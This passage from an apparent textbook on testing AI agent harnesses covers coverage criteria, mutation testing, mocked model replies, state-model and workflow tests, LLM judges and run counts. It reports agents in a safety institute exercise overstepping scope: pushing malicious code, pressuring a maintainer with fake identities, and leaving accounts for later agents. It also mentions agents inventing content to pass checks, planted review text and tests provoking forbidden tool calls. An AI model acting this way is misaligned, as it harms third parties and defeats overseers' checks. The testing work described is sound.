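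The pairwise set misses the first fault because it lacks 100, the only test that reveals it. The MC/DC set misses the last fault because it contains no call that is both approved and blocked. A coverage tool wouldn't warn the tester, since the same four tests also satisfy MC/DC for the faulty guard. If the tester had used 111 instead of 001, the set would still satisfy MC/DC and would find this fault, but it would miss a guard that enforces blocks only for risky tools.

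None of these sets reveals the missing "send mail" entry in the administrators' list. The guard's code is correct, but without that entry it treats sending mail as not risky. Tests with other tools can exercise every branch and condition of the guard without exposing the problem. Code coverage measures only existing code, so it can't reveal a missing list entry or check.

### When input combinations guarantee branch coverage

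The combinations of settings in a test suite and the branches it runs are different things to measure, but Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2015), in *Measuring and Specifying Combinatorial Coverage of Test Input Configurations*, found a condition under which the first guarantees the second. NIST states it in its answers to frequently asked questions as

Mₜ + Bₜ > 1.

Mₜ is the share of all t-way input combinations that the tests cover. Bₜ is the smallest share of all t-way combinations that triggers any single branch. If Mₜ + Bₜ is greater than 1, the tests must cover every branch, because the tested combinations must overlap with the combinations that trigger each branch.

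For the permission guard, five of the eight combinations stop the call and three allow it, so B is 3/8 and M has to exceed 5/8. Any six different tests will cover both branches, while five could all be calls that the harness stops. Two well-chosen tests would be enough, but the condition also holds for suites that nobody designed with the branches in mind.

In NIST's example, a program runs one line if A and B are both true, and another if C is true. The answer mistakenly gives Mₜ as 0.25, which is the value of Bₜ, the share of the settings of A and B that triggers the first line.

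A complete covering array has an M of 1, so any B above zero is enough. NIST writes that B is always above zero, but it can be zero if a branch depends on more than t factors. Suppose the harness shows a warning only when a call is risky, unapproved and not blocked. No two of these values are enough to trigger the warning, and the pairwise set above never triggers it. An array of strength 3 would be certain to trigger it.

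*Input Space Coverage Matters* (Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues, 2020) recommends measuring input coverage as well as code coverage, because a test suite that covers the code well can still leave out rare inputs. For example, such a suite can miss the fault in which an approval overrides a block.

### Does coverage predict fault detection?

Suites with higher coverage usually find more faults, but they usually also contain more tests. To separate the two effects, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, generated 31,000 test suites for five large Java programs and counted the artificial faults each suite detected. Once they controlled for the number of tests, the correlation between coverage and fault detection was low to moderate. Stricter coverage criteria were no more informative than simple ones. They concluded that coverage is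 useful for finding under-tested parts of a program but shouldn't be used as a target.

Chen, Gopinath and colleagues later objected, in *Revisiting the Relationship between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (2020), to controlling for size by sorting test suites into groups of equal size, which they consider unrealistic. A tester who adds a test to reach an uncovered branch increases both coverage and size, so a comparison at fixed size can hide some of the benefit of pursuing coverage.

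Mutation testing measures more directly whether tests detect faults. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with a small change, such as "or" instead of "and". A test kills a mutant if it passes on the original program and fails on the mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the suite kills. To kill a mutant, a test must run the changed code, the change must affect the result, and the test must check the affected part. If a test sends the call 001 to the guard and checks only that the harness doesn't crash, it covers a branch but would detect none of the five faults in the table.

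Coverage and mutation score can differ even in a carefully planned test suite. *CAST-SecOC* (2026) describes tests for authenticating messages inside cars. The tests exercised every intended configuration dimension, but four configuration mutants survived, giving a mutation score of 80%.

Mutation testing takes a lot of computation, since the tester has to run tests on thousands of mutants. Some mutants also behave exactly like the original. If a harness counts steps one at a time, stopping at "50 or more" is the same as stopping at "exactly 50", so no test can kill that mutant. Small artificial changes also may not resemble real mistakes. *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* (Papadakis, Shin and colleagues, 2018) examined real faults in C and Java programs and found a weak correlation between mutation score and real fault detection among suites of equal size. Still,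 the suites with the highest scores found significantly more faults than random suites of the same size.

Most testers trust a low coverage figure more than a high one. Low coverage shows a gap in the tests, because a test cannot reveal a fault in code it never runs. Tests can still miss faults when coverage is high, because they may run the faulty code with values that don't trigger the fault or fail to check the result.

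### A model has no branches to cover

Much of what the office assistant does depends on which tool the model calls next, but no branch in any source code represents that choice. The program that runs a language model does much the same arithmetic whichever tool the model picks, so a few prompts can execute nearly all of the program's code and reveal almost nothing about how the model behaves.

*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) proposed neuron coverage as a substitute, defined as the share of a network's neurons that at least one test activates above some threshold. But an active neuron, unlike a branch, doesn't correspond to a choice that a programmer wrote and a tester can check. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) found that test suites with higher neuron coverage detected fewer defects and contained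 inputs that were less natural. Its experiments used networks much simpler than today's language models. Testers outside the provider also can't access the neurons of many current models.

Testers can still cover the graph of a declared workflow or estimate path coverage from an agent's trajectories. Ordinary code coverage applies to the harness.

### How thoroughly developers test agent harnesses

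Xiong and colleagues measured this for ten open-source agent systems. They focused on model-dependent code, the parts of the harness that use the model's output directly or indirectly. To find it, they built an analysis tool that starts wherever the harness calls a model and follows the output through assignments, function calls and decisions. In the office assistant, model-dependent code would include the code that reads the tool name and the code that checks permissions, but not the code that loads the settings at the start.

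Each system had at least 10,000 stars on GitHub, a rough sign of popularity. On average, model-dependent code made up 22% of the lines but 32% of the branches, so it contains more decisions per line than the rest. The table shows the percentage of this code that the developers' own tests covered.

| System | Lines covered | Branches covered | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Code | 92.83 | 83.09 | 70.94 |
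| Roo Code | 68.14 | 62.18 | 60.86 |
| OpenClaw | 56.73 | 50.55 | 53.18 |
| OpenHands | 54.91 | 53.42 | 41.66 |
| Aider | 53.87 | 48.93 | 35.10 |
| SWE-agent | 44.81 | 44.15 | 24.11 |
| Browser Use | 28.30 | 25.48 | 25.23 |
| PR-Agent | 27.09 | 25.76 | 16.91 |
| GPT Researcher | 10.67 | 11.49 | 4.47 |
| RD-Agent | 5.39 | 6.73 | 3.58 |
| Average | 44.27 | 41.18 | 33.60 |

About 38% of the mutants were in code that no test ran, and another 26% survived although a test ran them, so more coverage alone would not have been enough.

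The developers tested model-dependent code about as thoroughly as their codebases overall. Tests covered 49.48% of lines and 36.84% of branches across the entire codebases, and the model-dependent code had slightly lower line coverage and slightly higher branch coverage. These figures count only each project's automated tests, not code the developers exercised by running the agent on benchmarks or trying it by hand.

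Xiong and colleagues classified a random sample of 700 decisions in the model-dependent code to see which kinds developers test least thoroughly. Existing tests exercised every outcome for 26% of the decisions, some outcomes for 25%, and none for 50%. Full coverage was rarest, at 14%, for orchestration, the code that controls how the agent's work proceeds. It was 18% for both error recovery and the handling of results returned to the agent, and 38% for decisions about tool actions.

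The form of the data made a similar difference. Tests fully covered 43% of the decisions that depend on the contents of a tool call, but only 18% of those that depend on free text from the model. A tool call follows a fixed format, so valid examples are easy to write and vary. An orchestration decision may depend on everything that has happened in the run so far, so the tester has to reconstruct that history before testing the decision.

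Policy guards, which are decisions like the office assistant's permission check, did best, with 15 of 30 fully covered. The other 15 lacked a test for at least one outcome. Full coverage here is a weaker standard than MC/DC, since the tests 100 and 000 would be enough for the assistant's guard.

### Generating tests for the harness

Harnesses may be hard to test partly because consistent test situations take work to build. Kimi Code has high coverage, and its developers wrote reusable helpers that build valid model replies, tool calls and sequences of interactions. OpenClaw's corresponding test code is less systematic, so a developer who wants to reach a decision deep in the harness often has to build a consistent situation from scratch.

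Xiong and colleagues built a test generator, HarnessTester, around this observation. It finds model-dependent code that no test covers and has a language model write tests for it. The model is told to follow the rules for how parts of the harness interact, such as which fields a tool call must contain, and it can look up the relevant definitions in the code. In two hours per project, HarnessTester raised line coverage of the model-dependent code by an average of 26 percentage points and branch coverage by 25. Xiong and colleagues are inconsistent about how much larger its gain in line coverage was than that of the best competing tools, giving 76% in one place and 82% in another.

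They also tried the generator on 250 bugs that developers had already fixed. It received the location of each bug but detected only 43, so aiming tests at the faulty code was not enough to reveal most of the faults. The best competing tools detected two, and a version of the generator without the rules and lookups detected 15.

HarnessTester found 122 bugs in more recent versions of the ten systems, and 88 of these bugs were previously unknown. The developers have confirmed 69 of those 88. The search covered 100 functions per codebase and cost about $82 in total, which suggests that many harness bugs are cheap to find.

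One of the new bugs exposed secrets. Browser Use, an agent that operates a web browser, saves a history of its actions and is supposed to mask passwords and similar data first. The masking function handled text and dictionaries inside a list but left a list inside another list unchanged, so a password in the inner list ended up in the saved file. In the simplified code that Xiong and colleagues print, the branch that leaves inner lists unchanged also handles harmless values such as numbers, so a test with a number would have covered the branch without revealing the leak.

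### Scripted replies in place of the model

Developers can test a harness repeatably only if they control what the model returns. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) describes how teams at BMW and Amazon Web Services do this with mocks. A mock is a stand-in with the same interface as the real component. The harness sends its request as usual, and the mock returns text or a tool call that the tester wrote in advance. The harness then processes this like any other reply. If the tools and the starting state are fixed too, the harness takes the same path every time. The test is also fast and incurs no model fees.

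The tester writes assertions, which are automatic checks on the recorded trajectory. For the office assistant, a test can set the account to "administrator" and the mode to "ask before risky ones", and have the mock return a "send mail" call. The assertion checks that a request for approval comes before the email. The missing list entry makes this test fail on every run, even if the real model would send mail in only one run out of a hundred. The test can run automatically after each code change, and a failure can stop the release.

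A test can also switch between scripted and real replies. In one test of BMW's driver assistant, the mock supplies the start of the conversation, in which the agent offers a diagnosis, checks the vehicle and reports that everything is fine. The driver then asks for winter tyres, and the real model takes over. The test checks that the model looks up the available appointments and books one with the right details. The scripted start puts the agent in the intended situation, but the result can vary between runs because the last part tests the model's own behaviour.

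Kohl and colleagues report 96% total coverage for the driver assistant. The tests ran 135 of 136 statements but appear to have missed six of the 20 branches, which would put branch coverage at 70%. The total is higher because the tool counts statements and branches together. The measured code is far smaller than a harness such as OpenClaw's. Kohl and colleagues say their methods made failures easier to trace and tests cheaper to run, but acknowledge that their evidence for this is only qualitative.

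A test with a fully mocked model shows what the harness does if the model makes a certain call, but not how often the real model makes that call, whether it chooses the right tool, or whether a malicious web page can cause it to send private data. If the provider replaces the model with a worse one, these tests still give the same results.

The scripted replies must also resemble real ones. HarnessTester raised seven false alarms alongside the 43 old bugs it detected. In one, the test left a required field out of a tool call and would pass only if the harness handled the omission in a way its developers had never promised. But if every scripted reply is well-formed, the tests can pass even though the real model's malformed output crashes the harness. Kohl and colleagues add that a test that mocks every interacting component gives no real insight into how the components work together.

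Mocks can also produce calls that the real model might never make, which is useful for testing permission checks. The harness should stop an unapproved email even if the current model would never send one, because a later model might, or the same model might after reading an attacker's instructions.

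## Deriving tests from a model of the system

Branch and path coverage require source code. The office assistant does much of its work on websites whose code the tester has never seen, and the harness has no branch for a website state such as a full shopping cart. For these sites, the tester can write a state model, which maps a site's states and the transitions between them, and derive tests from it.

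### A shop with five states

The first step is to write the model, from the documentation or by using the system. The shop that the office assistant visits could have five states and eight transitions:

| Transition | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| log in | logged out | logged in |
| log out | logged in | logged out |
| add | logged in | item in cart |
| empty | item in cart | logged in |
| check out | item in cart | awaiting confirmation |
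| cancel | awaiting confirmation | item in cart |
| confirm | awaiting confirmation | order placed |
| continue | order placed | logged in |

The second step is to choose a coverage criterion. State coverage requires visiting every state, which the four steps "log in, add, check out, confirm" do. Those steps take only half of the transitions, so they don't satisfy transition coverage, which requires all of them.

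The third step is to generate routes. This ten-step tour covers all eight transitions:

log in, add, empty, add, check out, cancel, check out, confirm, continue, log out

No shorter tour exists, because "check out" and "add" must each occur twice. "Cancel" and "confirm" each need a separate "check out" before them. "Empty" and "confirm" each clear the cart, so each needs a separate "add" before it.

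A stricter criterion requires tests to cover every pair of consecutive transitions. The shop has 14 such pairs, and the tour covers nine. One of the missing pairs is "cancel, empty", so the tour can't detect a bug where the shop reserves the goods at checkout and then fails to empty the cart after a cancellation. The shortest single route through all 14 pairs has 22 steps.

In the fourth step, the tester turns the routes into runnable tests. "Add" becomes instructions to open the page of an in-stock product and click a button. Each test also needs a known starting point, such as a fresh account with an empty cart. In the last step, the tester runs the tests and compares the shop's behaviour with the model after each transition. A difference means either the shop or the model is wrong, and the tester has to find out which.

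### Chow's W-method

The ten-step route is a transition tour. *Test selection based on finite state model* (1991) lists the transition tour among the best-known methods for testing from state models, along with the W-method. Chow (1978) introduced the W-method in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines* to catch faults that tours miss.

In one such fault, the system responds correctly but moves to the wrong state. For example, "log out" might show the goodbye page but leave the session open. The tour ends with "log out", so no later step reveals the open session. Chow calls this a transfer error and a wrong response an operation error. Covering every transition finds all operation errors but not all transfer errors. Chow gives an example of a transfer error that tests miss even when they cover every pair of consecutive transitions.

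Tours also omit actions that the system should refuse. For example, the shop might accept a "confirm" request sent straight from the cart and place the order. The cart page has no "confirm" button, but an agent may be able to send the request without one.

The W-method therefore needs a model that gives a response to every action in every state. The shop has 5 · 8 = 40 combinations of state and action. Eight are the transitions in the table, and in the other 32 the shop should reject the action and stay in the same state. The tests try all 40 and check the shop's state after each one.

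To identify the state, the tester uses a characterization set, a set of action sequences that together distinguish every pair of states. Four single actions are enough for the shop: log in, log out, empty and cancel. Each works in exactly one state, and if all four fail, the shop must be in "order placed". Since a successful action changes the state, the tester has to restart and repeat the route for each of the four. After dropping tests that are contained in longer ones, the tester has 144 tests. The test "log in, log out, log out" reveals the open session, because the second "log out" should fail.

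In return, passing all 144 tests guarantees that the shop will agree with the model on every sequence of actions, however long, provided the shop has no more states than the model. The guarantee holds because the tests try every action in every state and confirm where each one leads.

A real shop may have states that the model lacks, however. If the model has n states and the real system has at most m, the tester must insert every sequence of up to m − n actions before the identifying ones. The characterization set sorts the system's states into at least n groups that respond differently. As long as some group contains two or more states, adding one action to the sequences splits at least one group. After at most m − n extra actions, each state is therefore in its own group.

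Each additional hidden state multiplies the number of tests by the number of actions. The shop needs 144 · 8^(m−5) tests, which is 1,152 for six states and 9,216 for seven. Suppose the shop counts cancellations and mistakenly places the order at the third one. It then has nine states, because it has to track whether there have been zero, one or two cancellations both in the cart and at the confirmation page. The guarantee would take 589,824 tests, or more than 400 days at a minute each. A tester who suspected the fault could find it with a single test that logs in, adds an item and then repeats "check out, cancel" three times.

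The method doesn't include a way to choose m. Peleska (2008) mentions a counter overflow as a typical hidden condition. He points out that hardware limits always make the number of states finite, but the resulting bound is far too large to be useful. Restarts also have drawbacks. A person has to restart some systems by hand, according to *Using a Minimal Number of Resets when Testing from a Finite State Machine*, and splitting a long sequence into shorter ones with restarts between them can reduce the chance of finding faults in hidden states.

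Chow tried the method by hand on three designs. He was checking the designs against their specifications, so m was the maximum number of states in the correct version, but the theorem also holds in this direction. A graphics command language with seven states and 18 inputs needed about 400 short tests, which revealed eight errors. Tests covering every transition would have found these too. For a process control module with five states and four inputs, 48 tests revealed a subtle error that tests of all transitions, or even all pairs of them, could have missed. Chow did not finish the third case, a telephone system.

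### When several responses are correct

The W-method assumes one correct response to each action. But after "check out", a shop might properly show either the confirmation page or a notice that the item has sold out. Tretmans's ioco relation, short for input/output conformance, allows for this. A system i conforms to a model s if, for every sequence σ of actions and responses that the model allows,

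out(i after σ) ⊆ out(s after σ).

Here out(i after σ) is the set of responses the system can give next, and out(s after σ) is the set the model permits. Silence counts as a response, so a shop that hangs after "check out" fails unless the model permits silence at that point.

The condition works in only one direction, since the system doesn't have to produce every response the model permits. A shop that always claims to be sold out conforms, even though nobody can buy anything. Similarly, if a model always permits an agent to decline a task, an agent that declines everything will pass. The tester needs additional tests to check that useful behaviour occurs.

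The condition also applies only to sequences in the model. If the tester leaves out what should happen when "confirm" arrives from the cart, a shop that places the order at that point still conforms. The tester has to write the refusal into the model, as in the W-method.

Because the shop can respond in different ways, a test has to branch, with one continuation for the confirmation page and another for the notice. Tretmans's method can generate tests that never fail a conforming system. In principle, the full set of these tests would also expose every system that doesn't conform, but the set is usually infinite, and the tester has to repeat each test until the rarer responses have had a chance to appear.

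### Interfaces and web pages

For graphical interfaces, testers often use an event-flow graph instead of a state model. Its nodes are events, such as clicks on particular buttons, and an edge from one event to another means the second can directly follow the first. The shop's graph has eight nodes and 14 edges, with one edge for each pair of consecutive transitions. A tool can build much of such a graph by opening windows and recording which controls become available.

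The graph doesn't record how the program got to its current state, so it can contain routes that no real run can take. Suppose the shop uses one "back" button for both "cancel" and "continue". "Back" can follow "confirm", and "check out" can follow "back", so the graph contains the route "confirm, back, check out". But confirming an order empties the cart, so there is nothing to check out. A generated test that takes this route fails even though the shop works.

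A tool that builds a state model by exploring a website must decide when two pages are the same state. If it compares the full text, a clock or a rotating advertisement makes every visit a new state, and the model grows without end. If it compares only addresses, it may merge an empty cart with a full one, since both can have the same address. Comparing the layout or the available buttons falls somewhere in between.

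In Chow's theory, two states are the same exactly when no sequence of actions produces different responses from them. A tool can't try every sequence, but it can try a few, as the W-method does. Whether to treat two states as the same also depends on what the tester wants to find out. A cart with one kettle and a cart with two are the same state for testing the "cancel" button, but may be different states for testing free delivery on orders over $50.

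Two pages that represent the same state of a website can affect an agent differently. For example, two product pages may have identical buttons, but if one has a customer review containing an instruction for AI assistants to order ten of the item, an assistant may act differently on that page.

### Having language models write the tests

Sanli, Kilincceker and Cetinkaya (2026), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Using Large Language Models for Automated Model-Based Test Generation*, gave five language models the state models of four systems and asked them for tests that cover every transition. They compared the results with GraphWalker, an established tool that generates routes by random walks, including a faster variant called "quick random". The best results came from Claude Opus 4.5:

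| System | Transitions | Tests that passed | Transitions covered | Steps | GraphWalker's steps (quick random) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic light controller | 18 | 44 of 46 | 94.4% | 89 | 107 |
| RISC-V processor | 36 | 54 of 54 | 100% | 105 | 114 |
| Parabank, a banking site | 144 | 46 of 225 | 100% | 351 | 727 |
| Testinium, a test management site | 259 | 358 of 358 | 91.0% | 657 | 1,149 |

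On average, the language model used 300 steps to cover 96.3% of transitions, while GraphWalker used 524 to cover them all. An ordinary random walk needed 6,916. But the last few transitions often take a random method the most steps to reach, so the language model's lower count may come partly from skipping them.

Parabank's 100% coverage needs particular caution because only 46 of its 225 tests passed. When a test reaches an impossible step, the evaluation restarts from a known state and still counts the test's valid parts toward coverage. Sanli and colleagues checked the tests only against the state models and never ran them on the real systems, so the study doesn't show whether the tests find faults.

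The study also ran each combination only once, and the results varied a great deal. When the prompt asked for "random" instead of "quick random" coverage, Claude Opus 4.5's coverage of Parabank fell from 100% to zero. The comparison also omits the most obvious competitor, conventional algorithms for finding the shortest route through every transition. This is known as the Chinese postman problem, and these algorithms solve it quickly for models of this size without ever taking an impossible step.

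Language models could be more useful for writing the state model itself, which takes people a lot of time. Sanli and colleagues didn't test this because they started from existing state models.

### The shop's model and the assistant's model

A tester can often write a model of the environment, such as the shop. The shop has a limited number of functions and responds to the same request in much the same way each time. This model of the environment also remains valid when the provider replaces the language model behind the assistant.

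With this model, the tester can measure which transitions the assistant's runs covered. The task "Buy the cheapest kettle" will probably take the assistant through log in, add, check out and confirm. A second task could be to find out the delivery cost at checkout, buy nothing and leave the cart empty, which gives the assistant a reason to use "cancel" and "empty". The tester can only steer the assistant toward these transitions, but can see from the trajectory whether it took them.

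A model of the assistant is much harder to write. The assistant's next action can depend on everything in its context, so each context could count as a state. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible contexts of just 1,000 tokens. This makes the W-method's bound useless. The method also assumes that the next action depends only on the state and the input, but an assistant can act differently in two runs with the same context.

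The tester has to learn a model of the agent from recorded runs or rely on one that the developers declared. A learned model shows which calls followed which, and how often. It only describes past behaviour, so the tester can't use it to judge whether that behaviour was right. A transition missing from the model may be impossible or just rare, and the whole model may be out of date after an update.

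A declared model specifies what the agent is supposed to do. Zhang, Thangarajah and Padgham (2007) worked with an earlier generation of software agents, which contained no language models, and tested each agent's components against the design models its developers had drawn up. The design models also indicated what kinds of faults to expect.

### Covering a declared workflow

Developers who divide work among several agents have to declare which agents exist, which tools each may use and which agents can hand work to which others. Kahani and Bagherzadeh automatically extract these declarations from programs that use OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building multi-agent systems, and turn them into a graph. Their four coverage criteria concern agents, allowed tools, forbidden tools and hand-offs. These criteria produced the 13 obligations for the airline system in the first section.

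The ten workflows in the experiment have 49 agents, 65 allowed tool uses, 248 forbidden ones and 41 hand-offs, for a total of 403 obligations. Most of the obligations are forbidden uses because their number grows with the product of the number of agents and the number of tools. The largest workflow has 12 agents and 12 tools, with 12 allowed pairs and 132 forbidden ones.

For each obligation, a language model writes a user request that should trigger the intended behaviour without naming the tool or agent. The program runs the request and checks the record for the evidence. If it is missing, the program shows the model what happened and the model revises the request, for up to five attempts.

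In one case, an assistant was supposed to hand over to a colleague who handles Spanish. The first request asked, in Spanish, for help with a translation, and the assistant replied in Spanish instead of handing over. Two more attempts also failed. The fourth request asked for a reply in Spanish or a connection to somebody who could help in Spanish, and the assistant handed over. Feedback helped produce a request that worked, but it also made the request less realistic, since the final wording comes close to asking for the hand-off.

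| Workflow | Allowed tool uses triggered | Hand-offs triggered | Forbidden calls elicited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 2 of 2 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Message filter | 1 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Social media | 3 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 2 of 3 |
| Deep research clone | 1 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Deep research (ydmitry) | 2 of 5 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Research bot | 3 of 4 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 12 |
| Value investment | 13 of 24 | 3 of 3 | 4 of 12 |
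| Autopitch | 4 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 36 |
| Financial research | 5 of 7 | 3 of 6 | 7 of 42 |
| Venture capital | 11 of 12 | 9 of 11 | 6 of 132 |
| Total | 45 of 65 | 31 of 41 | 23 of 248 |

The requests triggered 69% of the allowed tool uses and 76% of the hand-offs. The abstract instead gives 54 of 75 tool uses and 36 of 48 hand-offs, but the ten workflows declare only 65 allowed tool uses and 41 hand-offs.

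The value investment workflow accounts for 11 of the 20 missed tool uses. Many of its "tools" were hand-offs that the test program couldn't call as tools, so no request could have met these obligations. The other nine workflows reached 32 of their 41 tool uses. They missed tools mainly when the tool was two hand-offs away from the entry point, or when several specialists had similar roles and the coordinator chose a different one.

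In the last column, unlike the others, a success for the tester is a failure of the agent, because the requests tried to get an agent to call a forbidden tool. A stand-in for the tool recorded the attempt and refused it. Such an attempt might not be possible in a system whose harness never offers the forbidden tool to that agent. The remaining 225 cases show only that up to five requests failed to produce the call.

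The total of 23 may also be too low. In the customer service workflow, a request aimed at the seat-booking agent led the triage agent to attempt a forbidden look-up. The table shows no forbidden calls for this workflow, because each request counted only toward the pair it was aimed at. Under Kahani and Bagherzadeh's general definition of coverage, any test that produces the evidence should count.

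All these results come from a single run per workflow, so it is unclear how much the figures would change from run to run. Repeating the experiment would be feasible, since it took about 11 hours. The same small model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote the requests and played the agents, and all tools were stand-ins. Stronger models might do better at both writing requests and resisting them.

Unlike a state model, the graph does not record the order of calls, so a test suite could meet all 403 obligations without checking that a confirmation comes before a payment.

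### The model as an oracle

Besides supplying routes, a state model can serve as the oracle, or part of it. For the rule "no order without confirmation", the checker reads the trajectory from the beginning and sets a marker when the user confirms. If the assistant places an order while the marker is not set, the run fails. The tester has to decide when a confirmation expires. If the user approves one kettle and the assistant then changes the quantity to ten, the checker should clear the marker.

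NASA's Remote Agent, the spacecraft controller that engineers tested with pairs of settings, had an automatic oracle of this kind. Its planner worked from a list of more than 200 constraints on the timing of activities, such as which engine states may follow each other. *Automatic Generation of Test Oracles* (Feather and Smith, 1999) describes a program that translated each constraint into a database query. Another program loaded a finished plan into the database, and the queries checked it for violations. Checking a typical plan took about two minutes, and the team applied the checker to thousands of test cases. When the constraints changed, the team could regenerate the queries.

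The checker was much simpler than the planner because it only had to examine one schedule, while the planner had to search through many. Similarly, the assistant may take 40 steps to find a good kettle, but checking the shop rule takes only one pass through the record to look for a confirmation.

A rule can also hold without having been tested. For example, a plan with no thrust trivially satisfies the rule that every period of thrust must be followed by an idle period. The planning experts therefore wanted to know which constraints each plan had exercised, and the checker reported trivial cases separately. For the office assistant, 100 runs without a violation are weak evidence if only 12 of them placed an order.

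The checker's main weakness was that it took its rules from the planner's own constraints, so if engineers had left out a constraint, both programs would have lacked it. The planner's language could not express some simple requirements as single constraints, so engineers had split each of these into several. As a partial remedy, Smith, the planning expert of the two, wrote some of the original requirements directly as database queries, which checked whether the split versions achieved what the engineers wanted.

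Feather and Smith also had to make sure that the checker caught errors. Each plan came with a record of the planner's reasons for every activity, and the constraints in this record had to match those the checker found relevant. They also planted errors in correct plans to see whether the checker detected them.

None of this shows whether an open task was done well. If the assistant has to choose a birthday present for Dana, a tester can use a state model to verify that it stayed within budget and asked before ordering, but not that the present was a good choice. Some tasks become checkable if the tester controls the environment. For example, a program can find the cheapest kettle in a test shop with known prices. A small experiment by Kahani and Bagherzadeh, in which a tool returned garbled data, showed a similar limit. The automatic check required the agent to call the tool, give a substantial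 reply and keep raw error messages out of it. The agent sometimes made up plausible content from the garbled data and still passed.

For the open part of a task, testers often use a language model as a judge. The judge can read the whole trajectory and assess whether the present suits Dana, but checking is no longer much easier than planning, because the judge has to do much of the search itself to decide whether the assistant overlooked a better present. It may also share the assistant's blind spots, especially if both use the same underlying model, and a web page that misled the assistant may mislead the judge too.

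Even a fairly accurate judge can produce mostly false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 runs are bad, and the judge flags 90% of the bad runs and 5% of the good ones. It will flag 18 bad runs and 49 good ones, so nearly three quarters of its alarms are false. A correct rule checker with a complete record produces no false alarms, so it makes sense to check every requirement that can be stated as a rule this way and leave only the rest to the judge. Testers can check the judge much as Feather and Smith checked theirs, by planting errors in good trajectories and counting how many it catches.

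## How many runs are needed, and how much stays unseen

The office assistant's behavior can vary by chance, so the tester has to run each row of a covering array more than once. Suppose the assistant does something unsafe in one of 20 runs when it has an administrator account and is in the mode "ask before risky ones". A single run has a 95% chance of missing the problem, but that pair of settings would still count as covered.

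### Seeing a rare failure at least once

Suppose a failure occurs with probability p in each run and the runs are independent. Then n runs all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, this must be at most 0.05, so the tester needs

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), rounded up.

| Failure rate | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

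For small p, the number of runs needed is close to 3/p, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p. By the same formula, a tester who sees no failures in 59 runs can rule out a failure rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence. A rate of 2% remains quite possible, since it would produce 59 clean runs 30% of the time.

These numbers assume that the checker catches every failure. If a judge model misses half of them, it catches a 5% failure in only 2.5% of runs, and the tester needs 119 runs. The 95% also applies to one failure at a time. If the assistant has ten independent failures that each occur in 5% of runs, 59 runs have only a 61% chance of revealing all ten. Raising that chance to 95% takes 103 runs.

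### Fresh arrays instead of repeated rows

If a 5% failure can occur in any configuration, seven passes through the nine-row array (63 runs) are enough. If the failure needs a particular pair of values, only one row per pass can reveal it, so the tester needs 59 passes (531 runs), which take about nine hours at a minute per run. A failure tied to a single value, such as the administrator account, can occur in three rows per pass, so 20 passes (180 runs) are enough.

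The tester can run a different set of nine rows each time. The original array used the remainders of a + b and a + 2b for the channel and the account. Adding 0, 1 or 2 to each sum before taking the remainder gives nine different arrays. Each contains every value pair exactly once, and together they contain all 81 configurations.

Cycling through these arrays still gives every pair its 59 runs, and it can also reveal failures that need three values. The original array never combines a shop, the "never ask" mode and text that arrives by email, so repeating its rows can't reveal a failure that needs all three. Rotating the nine arrays produces this triple at least 18 times in 59 passes, which gives at least a 60% chance of revealing a failure that occurs in 5% of runs with that triple.

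The same reasoning applies to whatever the array doesn't specify, such as the text of a web page. If every page with hidden instructions misleads the assistant in 5% of runs, 59 runs with one page will probably reveal the problem. But if 5% of such pages mislead it every time and the others never do, 59 runs with one page have only a 5% chance of revealing it. Using a new page in each run gives a 95% chance in both cases. Repeating an identical run becomes useful after a failure, to measure how often that exact situation goes wrong.

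### Ten runs out of 122

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, had agents attempt a security challenge on two simulated computer networks in July 2026. It made 122 runs with seven models, with open internet access and with the developers' filters against cyber misuse switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in ten of these runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused.

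Ten runs out of 122 is a rate of 8.2%. At that rate, 36 runs would give a 95% chance of seeing such behaviour at least once. But the rate differed greatly between models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Rate | Runs needed at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% | 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% | 104 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | unknown | unknown |
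| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 36 |

A tester who relied on the pooled rate would make nearly three times as many runs as Mythos 5 requires, but would still have a 35% chance of seeing nothing from GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol is very uncertain, because one run out of 35 is compatible with any rate from about 0.5% to 15%. The other five models had 44 clean runs in total, which rule out only a combined rate above 6.6%.

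Pooling also hides differences between tasks. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the permitted scope. Agents also took unsanctioned action in some runs with correct instructions, so the mistake doesn't fully explain the behaviour. Still, a tester who corrected the prompts could easily find a different rate.

The runs were not independent either. One agent left messages on GitHub that offered to collaborate and explained how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. In the most extreme case, if one of the ten runs set off the other nine, they would count as one event in 122 runs. A tester would then need 364 runs for a 95% chance of seeing another such event. To make runs independent, a tester has to reset everything that one agent can change and another can see, which is impossible on the open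 internet.

AISI's security team discovered the behaviour when it noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. By then the activity had been going on for three days. The researchers then reviewed all 122 runs. If they had checked only whether each agent solved the challenge, they would have missed the behaviour, however many runs they made. AISI cautions that it can't yet say how likely such behaviour is under other conditions.

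### Pass, fail or inconclusive

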